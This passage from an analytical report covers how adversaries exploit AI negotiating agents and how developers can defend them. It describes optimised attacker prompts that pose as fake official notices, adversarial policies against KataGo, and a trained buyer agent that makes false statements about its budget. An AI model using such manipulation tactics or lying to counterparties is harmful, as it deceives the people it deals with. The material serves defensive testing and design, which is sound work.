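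In ultimatum bargaining, the players had to agree on how to split 100, and each had a cost of 30, so a deal left a joint surplus of 40. In the auction, both bidders valued an item at 30, and whoever made the higher sealed bid won and paid that amount. In the trade game, the attacker was a buyer who valued the good at 80, and the target was a seller with a cost of 40. In the last game, the players could fund a project that needed 100 and was worth 70 to each. Each made a secret contribution and got it back if the total fell short.

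The attacker started with a plain prompt that explained the game and told it to maximise its own payoff. In each of five rounds, the search generated three variations of every prompt in its pool, tested each one in games, and kept the four with the highest average profit. It therefore tried at most about 60 prompts per target. Profit was its only feedback, and nobody told it which tactics to use or labelled its messages as attacks. The original attacker and the optimised one then each played 20 games against the target.

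These are the average surpluses in ultimatum bargaining, with the results of a later repair in the last column:

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Target after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
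| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the attacker got about half of the surplus from every target, so all six seemed to bargain competently. The search raised the attacker's surplus against every target, from a gain of 18.85 against GPT-5.2 to 44.50 against GPT-OSS-120B. All six targets lost money on average, although each could have refused the deal and ended with 0. For example, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of 100 when its cost was 30.

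The paper's confidence intervals for these results seem to be mislabelled. It describes them as intervals for the attacker's gain, but the one for GPT-OSS-120B runs from 65.0 to 65.0, and the gain was 44.50. That interval fits the attacker's surplus, which was 65 in all 20 games. The other five intervals also centre on the surplus. For GPT-5.2, the interval is 25.28 to 52.92, around a surplus of 39.10. If the interval for the gain is equally wide, it runs from about 5 to 33. The attacker almost certainly gained against GPT-5.2, but the gain of 18.85 is only a rough estimate.

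The attacker earned least from GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 lost much more than Kimi-K2 did. The likely reason is that GPT-5.2 sometimes refused to deal. When every game ends in a deal, the attacker's and target's average earnings must add up to 40, as they do for the other five models. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which is 40 × 13/20, so it probably refused in about 7 of the 20 games. In the other 13, the attacker would have earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20. Seven results of 0 and 13 near 60 would also produce an interval almost exactly as wide as the published one. So GPT-5.2 refused more often than the others, but the deals it accepted were about as bad as those of much weaker models.

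The attacker also gained against every target in the other games. In the trade game, it paid average prices of about 51 to 62 before the search, assuming every game ended in a sale. After the search, it paid about 20 to GPT-OSS-120B and 43 to GPT-5.2, and the five targets other than GPT-5.2 sold below cost on average. In the auction against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's surplus rose from 12.20 to 29.15, which means it won an item worth 30 for less than 1. In the project game, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 every time for a benefit of 70.

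Some of the optimised attackers' tactics were ordinary, such as extreme opening offers, false urgency and repeated questions about the target's lowest price. Others imitated official notices about rules and scoring, or gave a false technical explanation of what an offer meant. Wang, Politi and colleagues conclude that the attacker didn't rely mainly on prompt injection. But three of the four examples they discuss most prominently pose as notices from whoever runs the game, and they don't break down the profits by tactic. Such a breakdown would help a principal choose a defence, because giving the agent only the terms of each message would block a fake notice but not a low offer.

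The targets were also fairly easy to attack. Their basic prompt gave them the rules, their own cost or value, and an instruction to maximise their payoff, but they had no separate program to block losing deals. Newer models are available too, so a principal should borrow the study's method but not assume that a current delegate would lose the same amounts.

### Repairs against a known attacker

Wang, Politi and colleagues then used the attacks to improve the targets. They selected the games in which a target had lost money or, in the auction, the attacker had earned at least 25. The target model summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers put at the start of its prompt without retraining the model. When the same attacker returned, all six targets made money on average in ultimatum bargaining, and the worst auction results disappeared.

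The repaired agents still averaged between 1.55 and 9.30, far below the 20 that an even split would have given each of them. Their exploitability against that benchmark was therefore at least 10.7. Some of the shortfall may come from refusals, which count as 0. The study doesn't report how the repaired agents did against ordinary opponents, so it's unclear whether the new rules made them reject good offers.

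A bigger problem is that the attacker had optimised its prompt before the rules existed. Wang, Politi and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most repaired agents also did well against newly optimised attackers, while a minority needed more rounds of repair, but they give no figures. The main results show that a developer can easily block an attack it has already seen. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the developer could block a new one.

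### Why low loss rates don't rule out large losses

GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5 percent of negotiations against the whimsical strategies that Huang and colleagues generated, but GPT-5.2 seems to have accepted a losing split in about 13 of 20 games against an optimised attacker. These results can both be right because the first is an average over many strategies and the second comes from a strategy selected for its success.

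If 150 of 30,000 strategies always make a delegate sell at a loss and the rest never do, the average loss rate is 0.5 percent, but a counterparty that finds one of the 150 succeeds every time. If every strategy instead works once in 200 attempts, the average is the same, but the counterparty gains nothing by choosing among them. A tester can tell these cases apart by taking the strategies that worked and running each many more times.

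The search by Wang, Politi and colleagues selected the prompts that earned the most and kept rewriting them, so it could reach approaches that weren't in any initial sample. The studies also differ in other ways, including the game, the version of GPT-5 and the number of turns, so the gap between 0.5 percent and 13 in 20 doesn't measure how much adaptation adds. Comparing the same attacker before and after its search gives better evidence of that.

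Testing an agent against a few hostile characters has the same limitation as testing it on a fixed sample. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the trained buyer scored 0.501 against sellers instructed to be insulting, more than three times the score of the most capable reasoning models. It also kept a positive surplus against sellers who begged. But these sellers played fixed roles, and nobody optimised them against the trained buyer. A seller that could practise against the buyer might do better with tactics other than insults or begging.

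### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Research on the board game Go suggests that even a much stronger negotiator could still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use the copy's network to evaluate any position but couldn't see the numbers inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access.

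Training the first adversary took only 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without searching ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program with about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. The adversary won 95.7 percent of games against the repaired version at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent against the original version when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before it lost the ring.

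Both adversaries beat KataGo but were poor Go players, losing to human amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. Similarly, a delegate that beats every rival in a tournament could still lose to a weak negotiator that has learned to exploit a particular mistake the delegate makes.

The adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs that it hadn't trained against, 6.1 percent against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. Other people used it against several more programs. A counterparty that can't rent an exact copy of the delegate may likewise be able to find an attack that works on another model and adapt it by hand.

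KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Eventually, a version trained this way lost none of its 50 games against the original adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of its games against the same version playing at a stronger setting.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs more thoroughly. The table shows how often each repaired program lost, first to existing attacks and then to an adversary trained against it. The amount of search differs between the results, so the rows can't be used to rank the repairs.

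| Repair | Losses to earlier attacks | Losses to a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the ring attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new adversary in the first row used only 8 percent as much computation as the repair, and the one in the second row used less than 5 percent as much as the repaired program's training. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which human players find easy to defend against once they know about it.

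The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when the repaired program examined eight times as many positions. But a different adversary won 42 percent even when that program searched far more than that. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, while finding new attacks takes a lot. In the nine-round procedure, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

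A delegate may be less exploitable than a Go program because it can refuse a deal, and a firm limit caps what it can lose. But its counterparty can write anything, whereas a Go opponent can only place stones or pass, and that could make the delegate more exploitable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A principal can't use the Go results to judge how exploitable a given delegate is, but they are a good reason not to infer it from the delegate's average performance or its record against old attacks.

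### A test protocol

The tester should first fix the agent's whole setup, including the model version, prompt, tools, and any filters or limits around it. An attack on the model alone could overstate the danger if those filters or limits would block the resulting deal. Before the search for attacks begins, the tester should also write down the benchmark and a range of costs and values for the two sides.

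A delegate that learns from one negotiation to the next needs a second test with learning switched on. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one agent adjusts its strategy only after watching its opponent learn several times. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), research on this approach shows that such agents can steer opponents into equilibria where the opponents can be exploited. For example, a supplier might teach a delegate over several small orders that haggling never works, then raise its price on a large one.

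The next step is to optimise an opponent against the fixed agent, using the opponent's profit as the score. The opponent should run on a model at least as capable as one that a real counterparty could rent. A second search could score prompts by the principal's loss, to find flaws that a purely profit-seeking opponent would miss. The searches should start from different kinds of approach, such as polite haggling, false claims, fake notices and odd stories, because a single search can get stuck. In the nine-round Go procedure, for example, three of the repaired programs seemed fairly secure against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the final adversary beat all three.

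The tester should then run the best opponent in new games, because the opponent that scores highest in a search has usually been lucky too. Suppose 60 prompts are equally good and each earns 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 between games. If the search plays ten games with each prompt, the luckiest prompt will average about 27 in those games. New games remove this bias, but the tester needs enough of them. If an agent makes no losing deals in 20 games, its true rate of losing deals could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 games without a losing deal.

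After each repair, the tester should optimise a new opponent against the repaired agent. One search can start from the old attack, since a slight variation of it may still work, and another should start from scratch. The old attacks are still useful for checking that a later change hasn't undone an earlier repair.

The repaired agent should also face ordinary opponents, because safe play can do worse against them. In replays of logged games, *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* found that relying only on equilibrium strategies lost 418 to 678 rating points per game, and splitting evenly lost 443 to 603. A principal whose delegate mostly meets unsophisticated sellers might reasonably accept some exploitability in exchange for better deals. This trade-off is harder to justify for a single large contract, where the other side has strong reason to prepare.

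Finally, the report on the test should say how hard the tester searched. For example:

We ran five separate searches against version 3 of the agent. Each search tried 200 prompts and played 50 games per prompt, for a total cost of $2,500. In 300 new games, the best opponent left the buyer with an average surplus of 14, compared with 20 at the benchmark price. No deal was worse for the buyer than walking away.

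This shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 6. A counterparty willing to spend $25,000 might find a better attack, so the tester should also plot how the best opponent's profit in new games changes with the amount spent on the search. If the profit is still rising when the money runs out, the search stopped too early to show how exploitable the agent is.

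## Designing a negotiating agent that is harder to exploit

When a test reveals an attack that works, the developer can add a rule about it to the delegate's prompt or filter out similar messages, but a counterparty may find another attack. Restricting what the delegate can agree to, whatever it has read, also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. These restrictions usually also block some deals that the principal would have liked.

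### Limits in code

A program can check every message the language model tries to send and block any offer or acceptance beyond the principal's reservation value. If a buyer values an item at 80, the program would block any deal above 80, even if the model believed a forged notice or obeyed a planted command. Instructing the model in the prompt to stay within the limit is less reliable. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports that even leading models accept losing deals and fail to walk away when no good deal exists.

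The program must be able to identify what the delegate is agreeing to. In ordinary conversation, "75 would be typical" could be an offer, a hypothetical or a comment on the market. The simulator in that study gives agents separate tools for making offers, answering them and sending messages, so a message alone does not commit an agent to anything. A principal can copy this arrangement if the counterparty agrees that only formal offers are binding. The program should also check the total cost, since a price of 78 plus a delivery fee of 5 comes to 83.

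Keeping the limit out of the model's prompt stops the model from revealing it in words, but a seller can still look for it by asking for 90 and coming down a little at a time. If the limit is 80 and the delegate accepts the first price the program allows, it will pay 80 or just under.

A limit at the reservation value prevents losses but does not protect the agent's share of the surplus. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a program intercepted any reply in which the seller's model went below its cost. No seller lost money, but the trained buyer still took 84 percent of the surplus in completed deals.

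### Keeping the offer rule outside the language model

A developer can go further and let ordinary code choose the offers, so that the language model only reads and writes messages. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), which predates today's chatbots, reduces each message to its main move. For example, when a buyer complains that 275 is a little high for a ten-year-old TV and asks, "How about 150?", the message becomes propose(price=150). As *AgreeMate* (2024) describes the system, one component turns messages into moves, a second chooses the next move, and a third finds suitable wording in a database. *AgreeMate* itself uses a language model for all three tasks, which is simpler but lets the counterparty's wording influence the choice of price again.

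*FishBargain* (2025), an agent for people who sell second-hand goods online, chooses the price outside the language model. It sets a lower and an upper bound using the buyer's latest offer and the seller's bottom price, then draws a random price between them. The language model receives that price and writes the message. The random draw also makes the agent's concessions harder to predict.

*TERMS-Bench* uses a similar method for its simulated counterparties. A program sets the action and price, and the model is prompted to repeat the exact price and add no new information. A model might ignore that instruction, so a delegate built this way also needs a program to check that each message contains no price except the chosen one. The model that writes the messages shouldn't be given the limit either, so that it can't reveal it. In one transcript from the reinforcement learning study, an untrained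 buyer with a budget of $56 wrote, "I'll offer $56—my max budget."

A rule makes negotiation less flexible, as does letting a delegate see only the terms of each message. A poorly chosen rule also loses deals, as happened with the fixed schedule that Oh and colleagues tested.

### Structured protocols

The two sides can also agree on a fixed format for their messages. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this in August 2026 with two small language models, each bargaining against itself. The agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

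In the first version of the trials, the agents talked without a set format. In the second, they had to send offers, acceptances and rejections in a set format, with turn numbers and a deadline. The third added a program that checked every message and returned any that broke the rules. There were 30 trials of each version per model.

| Model | Version | Reached agreement | Share of maximum value, if agreed | Standard deviation |
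|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Set format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Set format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Set format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Set format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

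The set format raised agreement to 100 percent, but the rate in free conversation was already high. Albayaydh and Zhao first measured it at only 70 percent for Llama 3.1, because their program misread some messages. After correcting the program, they read the three remaining failures by hand and found that two were real agreements. In one, an agent had called the allocation "agreed-upon" without writing ACCEPT, the word the program searched for. With 30 trials, a difference of one or two failures could easily be chance.

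The misreadings are a good reason to use a set format, since a delegate that makes the same mistake could miss a deal or record one that nobody made. The checks mainly made the results more consistent. Llama 3.1's average stayed close to the 75 percent that an even split would give.

Choosing what to check is also difficult. The program flagged any offer that was worse for its sender than their previous one as a possible sign of confusion, but every concession in a price negotiation fits that description. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checks can't catch manipulation in a valid message, so a correctly formatted message citing an invented rival bid would pass. The results are evidence of reliability, but they don't show that the agents can resist exploitation, because nobody attacked them in these trials.

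A protocol can also remove the reason to bluff. In the study's auction, three agents made sealed bids, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Economists call this auction strategy-proof because no bidder can do better than to bid its true value, whatever the others do. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but not how much it pays. Suppose a bidder values the item at 90. If it bids 75 and the highest rival bid is 80, it loses the auction and misses the gain of 10 it would have made by bidding 90. If it bids 100 and the highest rival bid is 95, it wins but pays 5 more than the item is worth to it.

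Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The agent with the highest value won every time, so a principal who looked only at the winner wouldn't have noticed the difference. The errors were harmless because the next-highest value was 65, but they would have cost money against a closer rival. Bidding truthfully is the best strategy in this kind of auction, but a model may not follow it, so the principal can have a program submit the true value instead. That protects the bidder from its rivals, but not from a dishonest seller who sees the bid of 90 and invents another bid of 89.

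Even with a strict format, three agents succeeded only once in 24 attempts at a third task, which required them to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs within six rounds. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the task was too hard for a small model. Their success with two parties therefore may not extend to talks among several.

### Training the model to bargain

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate*, from April 2026, takes the opposite approach to a separate offer rule. Its researchers argue that such rules take the strategy away from the agent, and they train the model itself to choose good offers. The buyer and seller both started as copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, and only the buyer learned. They haggled over 802 products from Amazon, and the buyer's reward for a deal was

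(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the buyer's budget is 80 and the seller's cost is 40, a price of 60 earns the buyer a reward of 0.5. No deal earns 0, and any offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. In some negotiations the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer's best choice was to walk away. The buyer negotiated eight times over each product, and training made it more likely to repeat the choices from its better-than-average attempts. Sixty training steps used about 30,000 negotiations.

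The buyer agent first learned to open with very low offers. By about training step 12, it conceded so little that many negotiations failed. It then raised its opening offers and closed more deals, and after step 30 it lowered them again while still closing about 90 percent of deals. A developer who stopped training at the wrong time could end up with an agent that gets excellent prices but loses too many deals.

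The trained buyer averaged 0.766 on 128 new products, compared with 0.013 before training and 0.402 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning level. Other tests used sellers instructed to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer, and a seller that ran on GPT-5.4.

| Seller | Trained buyer's average reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's average reward | Deals closed by trained buyer | Deals closed by GPT-5.4 buyer |
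|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 0.402 | 92% | 92% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 or 0.227 | 73% | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 or 0.026 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75% | 91% |

Two rows give two figures for GPT-5.4 because the study's main text and appendix disagree. The trained buyer's advantage against insulting sellers is more than threefold according to the main text, but about twofold based on the appendix's figures.

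The study attributes the other models' poor results against begging sellers to "artificial empathy". But begging lowered GPT-5.4's reward only from 0.402 to 0.380, a smaller drop than the trained buyer's. The results show that the trained buyer haggles better in general, but not that it is unusually resistant to begging. The begging, insulting and unyielding sellers also ran on the Qwen model that the buyer had practised against.

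The GPT-5.4 seller is a better test of whether the training carries over to new opponents. Against it, the trained buyer earned more than twice as much as the GPT-5.4 buyer, although the published figures are not quite consistent. They list 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals. With 75 percent of talks ending in a deal, that share would mean an average reward of only about 0.31, which would still be well above the GPT-5.4 buyer's.

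The trained buyer also lost 25 percent of these deals, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would be the better choice only if each extra failure cost the principal roughly the whole available surplus. A failure could cost that much if the principal urgently needed the item, but the reward doesn't reflect this because it assigns no cost to failed negotiations.

Even after training, the buyer still needed the limit in code. The share of negotiations in which it went over budget fell from 10.35 to 0.10 percent with ordinary sellers, but was still 1.17 percent with unyielding ones. The reward also didn't discourage false statements, such as the trained buyer's claim that it could go no higher than $30. A principal who cares about honesty would have to include it in the reward or check for it separately.

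*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade* shows how much the choice of reward matters. The researchers trained two smaller Qwen models, first on example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning. Training on examples roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the models captured but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of deals again but lost some of the surplus. The researchers blame a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. Tough bargaining needn't reduce the number of deals, however. In their 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, the best performer opened aggressively and then made measured concessions, and it had the largest share of the surplus and the highest agreement rate.

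### Playing safe and exploiting weak opponents

Game theory offers a more cautious goal than maximum profit, which is to make the worst possible result as good as it can be. A strategy that does this is called a maximin strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it means choosing at random, with each move equally likely.

If a delegate has a firm limit, its worst outcome is that the other side refuses every deal and the principal is left with the outside option. A delegate that never agrees to anything has the same guarantee. Maximin play, which means choosing the strategy with the best worst case, therefore supports enforcing the limit in code but doesn't help the delegate choose among prices better than the limit. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) calls maximin play exceedingly conservative because it assumes that opponents will hurt the player even if they also hurt themselves.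 The paper proposes assuming instead that an opponent acts rationally with some stated probability and might do anything the rest of the time.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) presents a way to profit from a weak opponent in a repeated game without giving up the player's guaranteed payoff. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains how the method works. The player starts with a safe strategy and keeps a running total of what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes. It may switch to a strategy that targets the opponent's weakness only if it could lose no more than that total by doing so.

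Lucky wins don't count towards the credit. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy earns 0 on average against every move, so an opponent can't give anything away and the player never earns the credit needed to deviate from it. If the game also has a "pass" move that gives the other player a point, an opponent who passes once gives the player a credit of 1. If the opponent also seems to favour rock, the player can then choose paper. At worst, the opponent chooses scissors, which uses up the credit and returns the player to the safe strategy. If the opponent chooses rock, the credit rises to 2.

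A buyer's delegate could do something similar with a regular supplier. Suppose the item is worth 80 and another supplier will always sell it for 65, so the buyer is guaranteed a surplus of 15 per order. If the regular supplier sells the buyer three items at 60, the surplus is 20 each time, and the buyer is 15 ahead of its guarantee. On the fourth order, the delegate can demand a price of 50 even if failure would mean getting no item at all. In the worst case, the total surplus over four orders is 60, the same as buying from the other supplier every time. If the delegate made this demand on the third order instead, the buyer could end up with a surplus of 40 over three orders, below the guaranteed 45.

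This rule would also protect a delegate from a supplier that gives small discounts on cheap orders to make it overconfident on an expensive one, because the delegate could never risk more than the discounts had been worth. The danger exists at least in games, where existing methods for exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to modelling errors and deception, as Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*.

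The original guarantee applies to zero-sum games, and bargaining isn't one. Damer and Gini propose a method for two-player games in general. The agent weighs its confidence in a prediction of the opponent's behaviour against the risk it is willing to take. Any such method still needs a reliable figure for the worst case. Jeary and Turrini use the worst result that the player's own strategy could produce, which helps in games too large to solve exactly. But nobody can calculate that figure for a language model, and testing shows only how badly the model did against the attacks tried. A negotiating agent's guarantee has to come from something more reliable, such as a limit in code or a binding quote from another supplier.

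### The price of a lower cap

A principal can also set the limit in code below the reservation value, and so protect part of the surplus. Suppose the buyer values the item at 80 and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. With a limit of 80, a seller who has worked out how to exploit the delegate can take nearly everything. If the program instead blocks every price above 65, the best this seller can do is ask for 65, as long as its cost is lower. The buyer then keeps 15 in 65 out of 80 cases:

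(65/80) × 15 ≈ 12.2

The cap also blocks some good deals. An honest seller might agree to the midpoint between its cost and 80, which is the price that two agents who state their true limits would reach in the game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used. If the seller's cost is above 65, the cap makes this deal impossible. Such sellers are 15 out of 80, and the buyer would have gained 3.75 from each on average:

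(15/80) × 3.75 ≈ 0.7

On these figures, the cap is worth having if more than about 5 percent of sellers would otherwise take everything.

How much the cap costs the buyer also depends on how honest sellers with costs between 50 and 65 react. An equal split with these sellers would mean a price above 65, so the cap would give them less than half of the surplus. If they accept 65, the buyer saves about 0.7 on average, which cancels out the loss from the blocked deals. If they insist on an equal split and leave, the total loss rises to 2.8, and the cap pays off only if at least about 19 percent of sellers are exploitative.

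| Cap | Kept from sellers who would take everything | Lost from honest sellers with costs above the cap | Lost if honest sellers insist on the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 65 | 12.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Lowering the cap from 65 to 40 brings in another 7.8 from exploitative sellers, but the buyer could lose every honest deal. Without a cap, honest midpoint deals would bring in an average of 20. A cap below 40 is worse for the buyer even against exploitative sellers, because too many of them can't afford to sell.

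The cap doesn't have to be secret, but sellers have to believe it is firm. If a human often approves exceptions, sellers will hold out for one.

### Why a cap is harder to write for several terms

If a deal has several terms, a seller can respect a price cap and recover the money elsewhere. The seller might accept 65 but deliver two months late, leave out the warranty or charge for returns. If the delay costs the buyer 12 and the missing warranty 8, an item worth 80 is worth 60, and the buyer loses 5 by paying 65, a price the program allows.

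The limit therefore has to apply to the value of the whole package. The program could subtract the price and the cost of each unfavourable term from 80, and require a surplus of at least 15. The principal then needs a figure for every term and for each combination of terms that affect each other's value. For instance, a long warranty is worth little if the seller can cancel it at any time. Ten terms with three options each make 59,049 possible packages, and the counterparty can add a term that the principal never considered.

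People also care about things that are hard to put into such a formula. Oh and colleagues showed 180 people pairs of negotiations and asked which was better. A score based only on profit ranked the preferred negotiation higher about 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a score that also counted how far the buyer had moved the price and whether it got the item it wanted. The fuller score checks whether the buyer got the right item by measuring how similar text about the item bought is to text about the item wanted. That measure is unreliable as a safeguard, because a seller could describe a poor substitute in the buyer's own words.

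The program can reject any package containing a term it has no figure for, which closes most of these gaps but also excludes useful proposals that nobody expected. Wrong figures are harder to guard against. In the earlier land trade, a program that required a total of at least 100 would reject the bad deal, which is worth only 90 to community A. But if someone had entered 5 instead of 3 for each unit of forest, A's starting land and the bad deal would both total 150, and the program would accept the deal.

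## Preventing side deals with the delegate or its maker

A side deal is a hidden arrangement between the counterparty and the delegate, or whoever controls the delegate, that harms the principal. Limits in code stop a delegate from paying more than its principal allows, but the principal still depends on it to try for a good price within those limits, and a seller may be able to pay someone to make sure that it doesn't. Unlike a planted command, which hijacks a delegate that was loyal until then, a side deal can compromise the delegate before the talks begin.

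### How human negotiators get bought

People who bargain for others have long been offered side deals. A purchasing manager can take a kickback from a supplier. A broker who collects fees from both sides may care more about closing a deal than about its price. An employer can promise a union's negotiator a well-paid job once the union accepts a small pay rise, and a mining company can make the same promise to an official who negotiates its licence for a state.

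The payment in a side deal is often a favour. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the working paper version of economist Jean Tirole's 1986 article of the same name, describes defence contractors hiring civil servants they have dealt with and workers rewarding a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. Cash would be evidence of collusion, but a contractor can always claim that it hired an official for his talent. Tirole also cites studies of two French public bodies in which foremen mostly sided with their workers, so the foremen's superiors found it very hard to learn what went on in the workshops.

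### Tirole's model of a bought supervisor

Tirole's model has three levels. A principal hires a worker, whose effort the principal can't see, and a supervisor, who can see some of that effort. In one example, the worker makes parts, and an engineer tests a sample for faults and reports the result. The principal knows only that the parts have arrived.

If nobody can make secret payments, the principal can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports many faults.

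Secret payments ruin this arrangement. If an honest report would cut the worker's pay by 100, the worker would pay up to 100 for a clean one. Any such payment benefits the engineer, whose wage is the same either way. In this example the principal learns nothing from the reports and might as well not hire an engineer. Supervision becomes useful again if the principal can later observe something about the parts' quality and tie the engineer's pay to it.

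In a negotiation, the delegate corresponds to the engineer and the seller to the worker. The delegate may learn how low the seller would go, while the principal sees only the final price and the delegate's account of how hard it tried.

Under a collusion-proof contract, the supervisor and the person supervised can't both gain from a secret agreement. The principal can pay the supervisor as much for an honest report as the supervised person would offer for a false one, or reduce what that person would gain from a false report.

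Suppose an honest delegate would get an item for $60, while a bribed one would settle at $78, which the buyer would still accept because the item is worth $80. The seller gains $18 from the higher price. If the vendor, the company that supplies the delegate, charges a flat fee, it loses nothing by helping the seller. If it earns a quarter of every dollar saved below $78, it loses $4.50 by helping, so a $10 bribe would leave both it and the seller better off. Any share below 100 percent leaves room for such a bribe, because the seller gains more from the higher price than the vendor loses.

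The buyer can still benefit if the vendor guarantees a total cost of, say, 63. The vendor then earns 3 when it negotiates a price of 60 and loses 15 when the price is 78. The seller would have to pay it 18 to change sides, which is everything the seller stands to gain. Tirole allows for this exception, in which secret payments do no harm because the result is measurable in money and the supervisor is willing to bear all the risk. He thinks most human supervisors are unwilling to do so. A vendor with thousands of deals could take on that risk more easily than an employee, because good and bad results would tend to average out.

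The guarantee works less well for anything the price leaves out. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper on Tirole's work describes the same problem with regulated firms. A firm that keeps whatever it saves has a reason to cut quality that customers can't see before they buy. A vendor that keeps every dollar below 63 might accept a shorter warranty in return for a lower price.

### How large a penalty has to be

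The principal can also try to make side deals too risky. In the example, the seller and the vendor have 18 to share, so any bribe below 18 leaves the seller better off. If *c* is the chance of detection and *F* is the total penalty for both of them, the side deal stops paying only when

*c* × *F* > 18

With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 180, more than twice what the item is worth. A penalty that just repaid the buyer's loss of 18 would deter side deals only if all of them were detected.

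A cap in code lowers the penalty needed because it leaves less to sell. The table assumes that an honest delegate would pay 60.

| Highest price the code allows | Most the seller can gain | Penalty needed at 10% detection | Penalty needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 18 | 180 | 36 |
| 70 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 65 | 5 | 50 | 10 |

Tirole uses similar reasoning to explain why large organisations run on rigid rules. An organisation may forbid a foreman to excuse a worker's absence, even when only the foreman knows the reason is good, because a supervisor without discretion has little to trade for favours. Such rules prevent some sensible exceptions, just as a low cap blocks some good deals.

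Legal penalties can be large but may not deter side deals. According to *Free agent?*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover for breaking consumer law, including when an AI agent misleads consumers. A vendor with a turnover of £500 million could be fined up to £50 million. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected fine is at most £5 million, and a side deal covering millions of purchases could be worth more. Nor does a penalty repair the loss if the bargain can't be undone. The CMA's powers here protect consumers, so a business would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other laws.

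### What changes when the delegate is software

A seller can't bribe a language model as it would a person, because the model has no bank account or career. But the model's vendor has financial and commercial interests that a seller could appeal to, and the employee who edits the model's instructions or the manager who chose the vendor may have similar interests.

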